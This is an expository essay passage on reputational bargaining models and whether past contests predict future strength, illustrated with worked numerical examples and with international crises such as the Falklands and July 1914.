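### Waiting for a possibly obstinate opponent to give in

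Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study two bargainers who start out not knowing whether the other is obstinate. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least that good and rejects everything else. An ordinary bargainer cares only about what it gets and when, but it can imitate an obstinate one. The first party names its demand, and the second either accepts it or names an incompatible demand of its own.

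From then on, an ordinary party's only real decision is when to give in. If the parties can make offers often, a party that shows itself to be ordinary while its opponent may still be obstinate concedes almost immediately, so it gains nothing by proposing a compromise. Earlier models depended critically on who made the offers and how much time passed between them, as Levin (2006) points out in teaching notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*. In Abreu and Gul's model, these details stop mattering once offers are frequent.

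Call the demands a₁ and a₂, and the parties' discount rates r₁ and r₂. A discount rate of 0.1 means that a payoff loses value at about 10% a year while the party waits for it. Suppose party j is deciding whether to give in now or hold out for a short time dt:

- If it gives in now, it gets 1 − aᵢ. Putting this off costs it about rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)dt.
- If party i gives in during that time, party j gets aⱼ instead of 1 − aᵢ, a gain of a₁ + a₂ − 1. The chance of this is λᵢdt, where λᵢ is the rate at which party i concedes.

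If waiting were worth more than it cost, party j would never give in at that moment, and if it were worth less, party j would give in at once. The contest can continue only if the two are equal, so λᵢ(a₁ + a₂ − 1) = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ). This gives

λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

If both parties demand 0.6 and both discount rates are 0.1, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 a year. Each party therefore has a little under a 2% chance of conceding in the next month.

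Obstinate types never give in, so every month without a concession makes it more likely that the other party is obstinate. The believed probability that party i is obstinate grows at the rate λᵢ. If λᵢ is 0.2 a year, a 1% probability becomes about 2.7% after five years and 7.4% after ten.

Both parties must become certain at the same moment that the other is obstinate. Suppose the second party became certain first. If it were ordinary, it would then concede at once. An ordinary first party would anticipate this and hold out rather than concede just beforehand, so the second party could not yet be certain that the first was obstinate.

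This requirement determines which party has the advantage. Suppose the first party has a 10% chance of being obstinate and the second has a 1% chance. If each party's reputation for obstinacy grows at a rate of 0.2 a year, the first would reach certainty in 11.5 years and the second in 23. For both to reach it together, the second party's reputation has to jump at the start, which requires that party to give in immediately with probability 0.9. Out of 100 such parties, 90 concede on the first day, and the one obstinate party is among the 10 that remain. A second party that holds out therefore has a 10% chance of being obstinate, the same as the first.

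An ordinary first party gets 0.6 if the second gives in immediately and averages 0.4 otherwise, for an overall average of 0.58. An ordinary second party averages 0.4. A 10% chance of being unmovable is therefore worth almost all of the disputed part of the pie, if the other side's chance is much smaller.

If each party has a 1% chance of being obstinate, neither has a reason to give in at the start. They hold out for about two and a half years on average, and in one case in 10,000 both are obstinate and never agree. An ordinary party gets 0.4 of the pie on average, instead of the 0.5 it would get from an immediate even split. Together they waste a fifth of the pie, exactly the amount by which their demands overlap.

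### Why ordinary bargainers imitate obstinate ones

An ordinary party that admits it would accept 0.4 gets 0.4. If it instead holds out as an obstinate party would, its opponent may give in first, and it can still give in later if waiting no longer seems worthwhile. Imitation works even though obstinate parties are rare. As Abreu and Gul stress, a slight initial suspicion that a party is obstinate can grow into a strong belief as it holds out, because only ordinary parties give in.

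However, a party does not gain by imitating the greediest type. Suppose the first party, with its 10% chance of being obstinate, demands 0.8 instead of 0.6, while the second party still demands 0.6 and has a 1% chance. Conceding to the first party now brings only 0.2, so the second party loses little by waiting. The first party's concession rate falls to 0.05 a year and the second's to 0.1. Each would now need about 46 years to convince the other that it is certainly obstinate, so the first party's tenfold advantage in reputation no longer helps it. Its average share falls from 0.58 to 0.4.

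Demanding less can help a party for the same reason. Suppose the two parties each have a 1% chance of being obstinate, and one demands 0.55 while the other still demands 0.6. If the opponent still thinks the moderate party has a 1% chance of being obstinate, the moderate party's reputation for obstinacy will grow faster than the opponent's. The opponent will then give in immediately 40% of the time, raising the moderate party's average from 0.40 to 0.46. The effect is stronger when both sides have a smaller initial chance of being obstinate. If that chance is one in a million, the opponent gives in immediately 78% of the time.

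As obstinate types become extremely rare, delay typically disappears because the party whose reputation grows more slowly gives in almost immediately. An exact tie is an exception, as when two equally patient parties can each make only one demand, 0.6 of the pie. Abreu and Gul find that if there are also enough types to imitate, each party's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate, so a party twice as impatient as the other gets one third of the pie. When obstinate types are less rare, delay remains and reduces the value of the agreement. Researchers have since tested parts of this account in laboratory experiments.

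Abreu and Gul acknowledge that it may seem odd for the whole outcome to depend on a small chance that somebody is irrational, but they point out that in the standard alternative, a model Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, everything depends on slight impatience between offers. There is also an argument for expecting obstinate bargainers to exist. Özyurt cites work by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi showing that evolution will not eliminate them from a population if being rational carries even a very small disadvantage.

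### When a sensitive audience is a disadvantage

Özyurt combined Fearon's rising audience costs with Abreu and Gul's obstinate types, and found that Fearon's main prediction can fail. In his model, each state has the same chance z of being obstinate, meaning that it will never back down. Each state values the prize at v and loses w if they go to war. The states differ only in that the first one's audience cost rises faster.

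Faster-rising audience costs help the first state because it sooner reaches the point where it prefers war. But they also make each day of waiting worse for it, so it will keep waiting only if its rival, which has the less sensitive audience, is fairly likely to give in soon. An ordinary rival must therefore concede at a higher rate, which means that a rival still holding out gains a reputation for obstinacy sooner.

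The first state, whose audience cost rises faster, has the advantage only if v/w, the value of the prize divided by the cost of war, is greater than z/(1 − z), where z is each state's chance of being obstinate. If z is 10%, the threshold is one ninth. If war costs twice as much as the prize is worth, v/w is above the threshold, and the rival gives way immediately 70% of the time, as Fearon would predict. If war costs twenty times as much as the prize is worth, the threat of being locked into war is too remote to matter, and reputation decides the contest. A first state whose audience cost rises twice as fast as its rival's then gives way immediately 45% of the time, while the rival never does.

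The disadvantage comes from a penalty for backing down that grows quickly. Özyurt finds that a higher penalty from the outset is always an advantage. He suggests that mobilising troops may raise the penalty at once, while a free press may make it grow faster as the crisis continues. This could help explain why leaders make firm public threats in some crises and avoid them in others. Britain threatened Iran only mildly in the Abadan oil crisis of 1951 but gave Argentina serious warnings over the Falklands in 1982. These examples fit the model but were not chosen to test it, and they would also fit Snyder and Borghard's view that leaders commit themselves only when they already intend to fight.

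### What an ultimatum adds

In all these contests, a party can only hold out or give in. Many real bargainers can also threaten to end the dispute through a court, an arbitrator or a war. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) adds this option to Abreu and Gul's model. Its obstinate types are "justified" parties, who need time to collect evidence for their claims and issue an ultimatum as soon as they have it. Ordinary parties have no evidence but can bluff by issuing one at any time.

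The party that receives an ultimatum can settle on the other's terms or pay for a hearing, where a party with evidence beats one without. Suppose a hearing would cost the recipient a fifth of the amount in dispute, and a bluffer would always lose. The recipient will then settle only if the chance of a bluff is 20% or less, because above that the expected gain from a hearing exceeds its cost.

When a party can issue an ultimatum, not issuing one also affects its reputation. Suppose a party has a 50% chance of being justified, and in a given month 30% of justified parties would issue an ultimatum but only 10% of bluffers would. If the month passes without one, and we ignore the chance of a concession, the party's chance of being justified falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or 44%. Holding firm still improves its reputation, but not issuing an ultimatum damages it. If bluffers issue ultimatums more often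 than justified parties do, not issuing one improves its reputation instead, so having the option can either help or hurt the party.

Ekmekci and Zhang model a dispute in which only one party can issue ultimatums. That party stops bluffing once its opponent seems likely enough to be justified, because a justified opponent would never settle. The model therefore predicts a sudden drop in the rate at which disputes end, and Ekmekci and Zhang report finding this pattern in salary arbitration cases from American baseball and ice hockey.

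If justified parties find their evidence very quickly, the option to issue an ultimatum harms an ordinary party. Every day without an ultimatum is then strong evidence that it has no case, and it has to accept the other side's terms immediately. Ekmekci and Zhang show that when justified parties are very rare and there are many possible demands, the party with the option gets what it would have had in Abreu and Gul's model, unless opportunities to issue a justified ultimatum arrive at a higher rate than its discount rate. If they do, the arrival rate replaces its discount rate in the calculation. For example, two parties with discount rates of 0.1 would normally split the pie equally. If one of them can issue ultimatums, and justified parties get the opportunity at a rate of 0.3 a year, its share falls to a quarter.

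Giving both parties quick access to a court can be worse still. If both expect opportunities to go to court to arrive fast enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever builds a reputation for obstinacy. Each day of holding firm makes a party look more obstinate, but each day without an ultimatum makes it look less so, and the two effects can cancel out. The dispute can then go on indefinitely, even when justified types are extremely rare.

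## Why past contests are poor evidence of future strength

In Abreu and Gul's model, a bargainer gains a reputation by holding out within a single dispute. People often carry such reputations over to the next dispute, reasoning that a party that won its last few contests must be strong and so will win again. Strength here includes both how well a party would do in open conflict and its resolve, meaning its willingness to endure conflict rather than concede.

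A past win may not predict future wins, because a party may have won without being strong, or it may be strong and still win no more often than anyone else. In some cases past winners do only as well as everyone else in their next contest, and an observer should ignore the record. In others they do worse, and an observer could, at least for a while, bet against them.

### When weak parties copy strong ones

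Most bargaining contests end when one side gives way before any open conflict, so the winner had to stand firm but did not have to show that it could have fought. Weak parties can stand firm too once they notice that firmness wins.

Suppose 30% of parties are strong and always stand firm, and a fraction m of the weak ones bluff by standing firm too. The chance that a party that stood firm is strong is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7m). This is 100% if no weak party bluffs and 46% if half of them do. If they all bluff, it is 30%, the same as before the observer saw anything.

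How many weak parties bluff depends on how opponents respond. Suppose 30% of parties are strong, and opponents give way only if a firm party is at least 50% likely to be strong. If every weak party bluffed, opponents would resist and bluffing would fail, but if hardly any did, opponents would always yield and more weak parties would start bluffing. The share of weak parties that bluff therefore settles at three in seven, which makes a firm party exactly 50% likely to be strong. Firmness is still some evidence of strength, since it raises the probability from 30% to 50%, but only enough to leave the opponent undecided. If 60% of parties were strong, every weak party could bluff safely, and firmness would be no evidence of strength.

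Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that weak states have a reason to hide their weakness, because opponents who recognise it will bargain accordingly. When weak states succeed in hiding it, nobody can tell beforehand which of the states that seem ready to fight would do so. He also notes that a poker player cannot repeat a great bluff, because the other players use what they learn afterwards. The weak should therefore be able to imitate the strong for longest where contests end before anyone has to prove their strength.

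Conduct can separate the strong from the weak if the weak stand to lose more by it. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) argues that a threat is informative only if the expected harm from making it is greater for a state that is reluctant to fight than for one that is willing. A bluffer has no reason to keep quiet if making a statement carries no risk of harm.

For example, suppose a strong party loses 1 by standing firm, a weak party loses 4, and either gains 3 from a reputation for strength. Only strong parties will stand firm, so firmness identifies them. But if observers start to rely more on reputation, raising its value to 5, weak parties will stand firm too. Firmness stops being good evidence of strength because observers rely on it, which makes this an anti-inductive system.

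Weak parties can imitate strong ones by standing firm. If they do so as often as strong parties do, a record of standing firm is no evidence of strength. It would be evidence of weakness only if weak parties stood firm more often than strong ones.

### When winners ask for more

A party's success can also change what it asks for. Suppose a party demands ½ + e of the pie, where e is the amount above an even split. If its opponent refuses, they split the pie evenly. The opponent accepts with probability 1 − e/R, where R is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the party's reputation. A better reputation therefore makes any given claim more likely to succeed.

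On average the party gains e(1 − e/R) over an even split. This gain is zero if the party claims either nothing extra or an extra R, which no opponent would accept. The curve is symmetrical, so the best claim is halfway between, at e = R/2. The chance of acceptance is then 1 − ½ = ½, whatever the value of R.

| Reputation (R) | Best claim above half (e) | Total demand | Chance of acceptance | Average share |
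|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.70 |

These three parties won equally often, even though one claimed four times as much extra as another. Someone who counted only wins would wrongly conclude that they were equally strong. If the party with the best reputation had also claimed only 0.1, it would have won 87.5% of the time.

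The win rate is exactly one half because of the particular formula, but it stays constant under a wider range of assumptions. Whenever the chance of acceptance depends only on the ratio e/R, every party does best by choosing the same ratio, so all of them win equally often. If the chance were R − e instead, the best claim would still be R/2, but the win rate would also be R/2, so parties with better reputations would win more often. Reputation also affects the win rate in the original example once R rises above 1, because the party is already asking for the whole pie and a better reputation can only make acceptance more likely.

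A better reputation can even make a party win less often if refusals hurt the claimant. Suppose each refusal leads to a quarrel that leaves the claimant with ½ − c. The best claim becomes (R − c)/2, and the chance of acceptance becomes ½ + c/(2R), which is lower for parties with better reputations (larger R). If c is 0.1, a party with R = 0.2 claims only 0.05 extra and wins 75% of the time. A party with R = 0.8 claims 0.35 extra and wins 56% of the time. The second party is still much better off, but it would rank below the first by win rate.

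Something similar may happen with mutual funds. Funds with high past returns rarely keep them up, and Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021), in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance*, note that many researchers have therefore attributed those returns to luck. Berk and Green (2002), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, proposed instead that high returns fade because investors move their money to funds that have done well, and managers find it harder to beat the market as their funds grow.

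Suppose a fund manager's advantage over the market shrinks by one percentage point for every $100 million in the fund. A manager who starts with a three-point advantage will attract money until the fund reaches $300 million, and one who starts with six points will attract money until it reaches $600 million. Neither then beats the market, and the difference in skill appears only in the size of the funds.

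Berk and Green found the data consistent with 80% of active managers having at least enough skill to earn back their fees. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that their model mishandles funds whose investment returns push them away from the best size, which is reason for some caution about the 80% figure. In both fund management and bargaining, a good record changes the conditions of the next test, though the parallel is imperfect because investors decide how large a fund grows, whereas a bargainer chooses its own demand.

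### Which contests happen at all

A party's record includes only the contests that somebody chose to start. If a party is obviously strong, most potential challengers leave it alone, and those who challenge it anyway are unusually determined. Political scientists call this a selection effect, because the choices that determine which contests happen also affect how they turn out.

If two defenders each face 100 potential challengers who differ in how badly they want the prize, the stronger defender discourages more of them from the start and stops more of them overall.

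| Out of 100 potential challengers | Weaker defender | Stronger defender |
|---|---|---|
| Never challenge | 20 | 50 |
| Challenge, then back down | 40 | 20 |
| Challenge and press on | 40 | 30 |
| Share of open contests that the defender wins | 50% | 40% |

The stronger defender is safer, but its record in open contests is worse. This reversal depends on whether strength does more to prevent challenges than to stop those that have already begun. The stronger defender would also have had the better record if more than 25 of its 50 actual challengers had backed down.

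Fearon argues that challengers in international crises often take the defender's known strength into account before they start. He distinguishes general deterrence, which discourages challenges, from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop a challenger who has already made a threat. As in his model of rising audience costs, states that care little about the issue tend to drop out early, so those that remain are increasingly likely to be willing to fight.

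If a challenger expected firm resistance and went ahead anyway, it was probably very determined. The defender then has little reason to bluff, so its counterthreat is credible, but the challenger is unlikely to back down. If the challenger expected no resistance, it may only have been looking for an easy gain, and even a doubtful counterthreat may make it back down. Across crises, therefore, credible threats should fail more often than doubtful ones. Fearon adds that credibility does not cause the failure, and that in any particular crisis a more credible threat would still have a better chance of working.

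Fearon uses this argument to explain a dispute over the same set of crises. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises in which one state threatened to defend another from attack, and judged that the threats succeeded in 34 of them. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined most of these cases and accepted only 10 as real tests of deterrence, with at most two successes. They removed cases in which they doubted that one side or the other seriously meant to fight. According to Fearon, this left the crises with the most determined challengers, where even sincere threats were likely to fail.

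He finds the same pattern in two crises involving Germany. In 1903, Germany was using gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela, and its diplomats had not expected the United States to resist. President Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated a large naval force in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. Germany agreed to arbitration, though it was far from clear that Roosevelt would go to war. In July 1914, by contrast, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, reportedly thought Russia about as likely to fight for Serbia as to stay out, and supported Austria's ultimatum anyway. Russia's military preparations soon convinced German leaders that it would fight, but did not make them stop.

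Britain's warnings in 1914 fall in between. German leaders had thought Britain less likely to fight than Russia, and they doubted its warnings until it declared war. Yet after Britain made a fairly clear statement on 29 July, Bethmann twice urged Austria to show restraint. By then it was too late, but Fearon thinks an earlier and costlier signal might have worked.

These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. Lebow and Stein instead think threats fail because leaders under strong pressure to act become biased and ignore warnings. Both explanations predict that threats will often fail in the most serious crises, but only Fearon's implies that the same threats may have prevented many other challenges that never became crises.

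His discussion also shows how hard it can be to say who won. A defender might threaten war but then make the small state it is protecting give up territory, and the challenger might not attack. The threat may have prevented a war or a larger concession, but the challenger still gained something by threatening force. Lebow and Stein at first counted part of the 1938 Munich crisis as a success for deterrence, then later coded the whole crisis as a failure, although their account of the events had not changed. Records of wins and losses depend on such coding decisions, particularly when the records leave out how much each side demanded.

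### Strength that both sides already know about

Selection affects which disputes become contests, and known strength also changes the terms the parties offer each other. Gartzke imagines a poker game in which each player keeps the same hand forever. The players would soon learn who held which hand. Those with bad hands would stop betting, so those with good hands would win very little.

He applies this to war with an example in which two states dispute $100. Fighting costs each of them $20, and the winner takes everything. If they are equally likely to win, fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. If the first state would instead win 70% of the time, fighting is worth $50 to it and $10 to its opponent, so both prefer any division that gives the first state between $50 and $90. The range of divisions that both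 prefer to war has moved $20 in the stronger state's favor, but it is still $40 wide.

To explain why they might fight anyway, Gartzke assumes that the first state does not know the second's cost of war. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, and the first state makes a single demand that the second must accept or reject. If the states are equally strong, the first does best on average by demanding $65. The second fights if its cost of war is below $15, which happens 30% of the time, and otherwise accepts. If the first state would win 70% of wars, its best demand rises to $85, and the second still fights 30% of the time. As in the example of rising claims, the stronger state demands more and is refused equally often.

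Gartzke goes further and concludes that states in this position should fight about half the time. He assumes that the first state demands the most that an average opponent would accept, which here would be $75 if they are equally strong. But demanding $75 yields an average of $52.50, while demanding $65 yields $54.50, so a state maximising its average payoff would fight less often than he says. His main conclusion does not depend on this figure, because whether a particular opponent fights still depends on a cost that the first state could not observe. The first state would already have adjusted its demand to anything it could observe.

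He compares this to share prices, which change only in response to surprises. If everyone has seen a party's past victories, the demands and offers in its next dispute will already reflect them. Whether its next demand succeeds then depends on things nobody knew beforehand.

Strength still matters once a war begins. A state with a 70% chance of victory will win 70% of the wars it fights, so victories in battle are better evidence of strength than concessions by opponents who never fought. Gartzke's argument holds only if beliefs are correct on average. If bargainers consistently overrate past winners, for instance, an observer who knows this can predict their mistakes. He thinks researchers can still predict peace fairly well, because many pairs of states have nothing to fight over or no means of fighting.

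### After a retreat

A contest can also change how much a party has at stake in the next one. In May 1975, just after the United States had left Indochina in defeat, Cambodian forces seized the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship. Jervis argues in *Deterrence and Perception* that the United States was anxious to use force to free the ship to show that it would still defend its other interests. Someone who had inferred from the retreat that it would back down again would have been wrong.

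The argument holds only if a further retreat does more damage than an isolated one. Suppose a party that stands firm wins a prize worth 2 but loses 3 in the fight, for a net loss of 1. If it has a good record, it gives way, because observers will excuse one retreat and it will lose only 0.5 in future disputes. If it has already retreated once, it stands firm, because a second retreat would convince everyone that it is weak and it would lose 2. The party is equally strong in both cases, but it is harder to beat when its record is worse.

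Jervis suggests that the damage might differ in this way because a state with a reputation for standing firm can avoid some confrontations without harming its image. Clare and Danilovic (2010), in *Multiple audiences and reputation building in international conflicts*, argue that past failures give a state an incentive to build a reputation for resolve if it also faces several rivals. In the example, more rivals would mean more future disputes in which a second retreat could hurt the state.

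Rivals may foresee this. Jervis asks whether poker players are more likely to challenge someone they have just caught bluffing. They might conclude that the player bluffs often, or that the player now thinks it too dangerous to bluff again. If they draw the second conclusion, a party's retreat makes its next threat more credible, and reputations are self-correcting. The domino theory holds the opposite, that one retreat leads to others.

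The reversed pattern may not be a stable guide either. If rivals never challenged a party that had just retreated, weak parties could retreat and then make threats that nobody tested, so rivals would eventually start testing them again.

There are also reasons to doubt that reversal is normal. A party that gave way because it could not withstand a fight may still be unable to. Jervis points out that people are slow to change their minds about others, so a party with a reputation for weakness may have to take obvious risks before anyone believes it has changed. He admits that nobody knows enough to say when a retreat will lead observers to expect another retreat and when it will lead them to expect resistance.

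Fighting can have the reverse effect and leave a party less willing to fight again. The political scientist Joshua Schwartz calls this "Dovish Reputation Theory", as the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* reports. A state that stands firm and fights may suffer a backlash among its leaders and public, who then become reluctant to use force. Schwartz expects this to be more likely when:

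- the aim was to change another country's regime rather than to restrain its aggression;
- few direct security interests were at stake;
- the war cost many lives or a great deal of money;
- the war ended in defeat.

Only the last condition involves losing. A costly victory might therefore both demonstrate a state's resolve and use some of it up.

### Winning by committing first

In a commitment race, the party that commits first can win even against a stronger opponent. Suppose one party commits to taking 0.8 of a pie, and its opponent would win a fight for the whole pie 70% of the time. If each side loses 0.55 by fighting, whoever wins, the opponent would average 0.15 from a fight and does better by accepting the remaining 0.2. Someone who knows only that the first party won can't tell that it would have averaged −0.25 if its opponent had fought.

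Fearon's distinction between commitments and costly signals helps explain why winning a commitment race is weak evidence of future strength. A costly signal shows others how much a party already wanted to fight, whereas a commitment can work even when everyone already knows the party's preferences. A party that would normally give way first can commit itself as effectively as a resolute one, if it has the means.

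A party may commit first because it prepared better or only because it was lucky. If 1,000 equally strong parties each enter five contests with even odds, about 31 will win all five by chance. They will look strong to anyone who doesn't see the other 969.

An early win may be evidence that a party tends to commit early, which is useful to know but different from strength. If half of all parties always commit to the larger share and half always wait, every past winner is a party that commits, because those that wait never get the larger share. A past winner can expect to win again if it meets a party that waits. But two past winners are certain to collide if they meet, compared with a quarter of pairs chosen at random. Both would then lose, though anyone who took their records as evidence of strength would expect one of them to win.

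Speed can be a stable ability, for instance if one party can always make decisions faster than its rivals. It then predicts who will win further races of the same kind, but not who would win a fight. Even in races, rivals who have lost to a fast opponent have good reason to commit sooner next time.

### When a record is a good guide

In a chess league, past results predict future ones well. Organisers decide who plays whom, and a win is always worth the same, so strong players cannot scare off weak opponents or ask for more points. Weak players cannot copy strong ones for long. Opponents study each other's games, but this seldom changes who is the better player. Bargaining contests lack most of these features, though some have more of them than others.

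For a past victory to predict future strength, whatever produced it must still be there. Suppose 30% of parties are resolute in any given dispute, and an observer knows for certain that a party was resolute last time. If there is a 20% chance that circumstances have since changed and reset its resolve at random, the party is 86% likely to be resolute now (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). If the chance of a reset is 80%, this falls to 44%, not much above the 30% the observer would assume knowing nothing about the party.

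The Falklands War is an example of how a state's willingness to fight can change from one dispute to the next. Britain had given up many other colonies and seemed to have little interest in the Falklands, so Argentina had some reason to expect Britain to give them up too. Britain instead fought to recover them. *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori 2016) uses this case to introduce a model of two successive disputes, where a defender's hidden willingness to fight may change between them.

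Sartori finds that reputations do not matter if resolve changes too easily, and may fail to form if it hardly changes. In the model, observers learn that a defender is resolute when it refuses a low offer that an irresolute one would accept. An irresolute defender that accepts the offer gives up the chance of seeming resolute later. The longer it expects to remain irresolute, the more it needs that false reputation, and the more the challenger must offer to get it to accept and reveal itself. Eventually the challenger is unwilling to offer enough. Past conduct is therefore most likely to matter when resolve is fairly stable but not fixed.

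The same reasoning implies that reputations are harder to form when everyone expects a much larger dispute later, because weak parties have too much to lose by revealing their weakness. If the larger dispute comes as a surprise, a party's existing reputation can carry over to it. Sartori also finds that reputations form more easily when the same two parties keep meeting. The challenger can use what it learns in later disputes, so it is more willing to risk a confrontation to test the defender's resolve.

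A past contest is better evidence when its stakes were similar to those of the new dispute. Jervis thinks observers will probably expect a party to retreat again if the new situation closely resembles one in which it gave way. It is much less clear what they should infer when the situations differ. In a crisis over Berlin, for example, Berlin's value to the United States might matter more than the earlier American defeat in Vietnam. The American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran probably made similar rescues seem more likely. But the main drawback American leaders foresaw was criticism from Third World countries, so the attempt was weak evidence of how they would act if they risked a clash with the Soviet Union. Jervis adds that scholars do not know whether a reputation belongs to a leader, a government or a whole country, or how quickly it fades.

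Finally, a record is more useful if the parties have not already reacted to it. Gartzke accepts that researchers could predict wars if they had information that the states lacked, though he doubts that they can often get it before a war starts. Similarly, a mediator who knows that one party has quietly won several comparable disputes may be able to predict the next one. But if the opponent also learns of those wins, it may offer better terms or avoid the dispute, and the party may raise its demand.

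## What international crises and laboratory contests show

A record of past contests can mislead people only if they use it. Historians can check whether leaders did so by reading what they said about their opponents during crises, and political scientists can count how often rivals challenge a country that has backed down. In a laboratory, researchers can make some players stronger and see whether the others work out which ones. All three approaches have produced evidence that people sometimes learn from the record, but much less evidence on whether they are right to do so.

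### Leaders who ignored their opponents' records

Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and international politics*, examines three crises in the years before the First World War, over Morocco, Bosnia-Herzegovina and Agadir, and concludes that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for.

His argument comes from psychology, and *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) summarises it before disputing it. When an opponent stands firm, its rival dislikes this and attributes it to the opponent's character. When the opponent gives way, the rival attributes it to the circumstances of that crisis and expects nothing in particular next time. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for resolve but not for lacking it. One weakness is that the circumstances may recur. If a country gave way because its army was far away, and its army is still far away, its rival can expect another retreat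 without forming any view of its character.

In his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, Press tested whether leaders judge a threat by the opponent's record or by its present power and interests. He used American and British archives to study how officials assessed Soviet threats in the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down, yet officials took its threats more seriously over time. The same officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations.

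In later work on the 1930s, Press found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it shifted towards Germany. He argues that they did not judge these threats by whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments.

These cases fit the argument that a retreat becomes poor evidence once circumstances have changed, but they do not show that officials were right to ignore the record. An official who expected the Soviet Union to retreat again in 1962 would have been correct, because it withdrew its missiles from Cuba, although the United States also made concessions.

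### Do rivals challenge countries that have backed down?

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that the sceptics looked for reputation where it is hardest to see. A leader who concludes from an opponent's retreat that the opponent cares little about its colonies may later mention only that lack of interest. Press would then count the leader as reasoning about interests, although the belief came from the retreat. Once a crisis has begun, leaders mostly discuss new information, such as troop movements, because they have already taken the past into account.

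Argentina's misjudgement of Britain over the Falklands illustrates both points. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought that Britain had preferred deals to force ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, and that it had most recently abandoned 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia. Argentine leaders drew on this history before the invasion but rarely mentioned it afterwards, so a study of the crisis alone would have missed its influence.

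To test the effect more widely, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded in a dispute without using force. They gave each retreat a weight of 1 in the following year and subtracted 0.1 each year after that, so a retreat four years earlier had a weight of 0.7.

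Their estimates control for the two countries' power, political systems and alliances, and for whether they are neighbours. In all but the first row of the table, the estimates also control for the possible target's number of recent disputes, since a country with many disputes has more chances both to yield and to face a new challenge.

| Possible target of a challenge | Compared with | Chance of a new challenge |
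|---|---|---|
| Backed down last year | Has not backed down for ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for recent disputes | The same | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the rival it yielded to | The same | About 60% higher |
| Backed down over territory last year (new territorial challenges only) | Has not done so for ten years | More than 15 times as high |
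| Has not fought and won for ten years | Fought and won last year | 50% higher |

The third row suggests that countries also learn from disputes they took no part in. A country faces about the same extra risk whether or not the leader who backed down is still in power. But the lesson does not carry over well between issues. Backing down over something other than territory had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges.

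These ratios don't measure how common challenges are. If a country had a 1% chance of facing a challenge from a particular rival in a given year, backing down would raise that chance to a little over 2%.

The study avoids two of the problems with crisis records. It includes pairs of countries that had no crisis, so it can detect challenges that a good reputation prevented. It also counts only disputes that the other side started. Otherwise, a country that started a dispute to repair its reputation after a retreat would look like a country that others saw as an easy target. Clare and Danilovic did find that, among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute.

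A common cause is harder to rule out. Suppose a political crisis at home makes a country unable to fight for two years. It may yield in the first year and face a new challenge in the second, even if its rivals look only at its present weakness. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still find an effect when they compare each pair of countries only with itself at other times. This comparison removes lasting differences between pairs, but it would not remove a temporary weakness like this one.

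Some of the fifteenfold difference for territory could come from having an ongoing dispute rather than from having backed down. A country that has just yielded over territory has at least one rival with a claim on its land, whereas many countries in the comparison group may have none. The evidence that a past victory helps is also weaker than the evidence that a retreat hurts. The benefit of victory appears only when the estimate accounts for how many disputes a country has been in, and is otherwise close to zero.

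The results count against the idea that a retreat normally makes rivals expect resistance next time. Rivals who expected resistance should challenge the country less often, not more. But the study measures only how often countries are challenged, not how much the challengers demand or whether they get it. It cannot show whether a country that yielded once is more likely to yield again, so the challengers may have been as mistaken as Argentina was.

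Other statistical studies have found less consistent patterns. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, Joseph Grieco found that countries that had failed to use force in past crises faced more challenges from the same opponent, while countries that had been defeated faced fewer, perhaps because the winners already had what they wanted. Paul Huth and his co-authors repeatedly found that countries that had been conciliatory did worse in later disputes with the same opponent, but they often found that countries that had bullied did worse too. If observers simply rewarded a willingness to fight, bullies should have done better.

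Governments seem to face a similar risk at home. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* reports that those that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a critic of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accepts that a country's record probably has some influence on its adversaries, but rejects the stronger claim that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The results on territory somewhat support that distinction, since they suggest that a reputation gained in one kind of dispute carries over poorly to other kinds.

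### How disputes can be too similar

In Sartori's model, past conduct matters most when resolve is fairly stable but not fixed, which could reconcile the two sides.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a resolute defender will fight unless it gets at least 30 out of 100, while an irresolute one will settle for 10. The defender faces two disputes, and its resolve stays the same between them with probability p. In the second dispute, the defender is offered 30 if it has a reputation for resolve and 10 otherwise.

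An irresolute defender that accepts a low offer in the first dispute reveals that it is irresolute. If it is still irresolute in the second dispute, which has probability p, it will get 10 instead of 30. If it has become resolute by then, it loses nothing, because fighting is worth 30 to it. The expected loss is therefore 20p, and the challenger has to add this to its first offer of 10.

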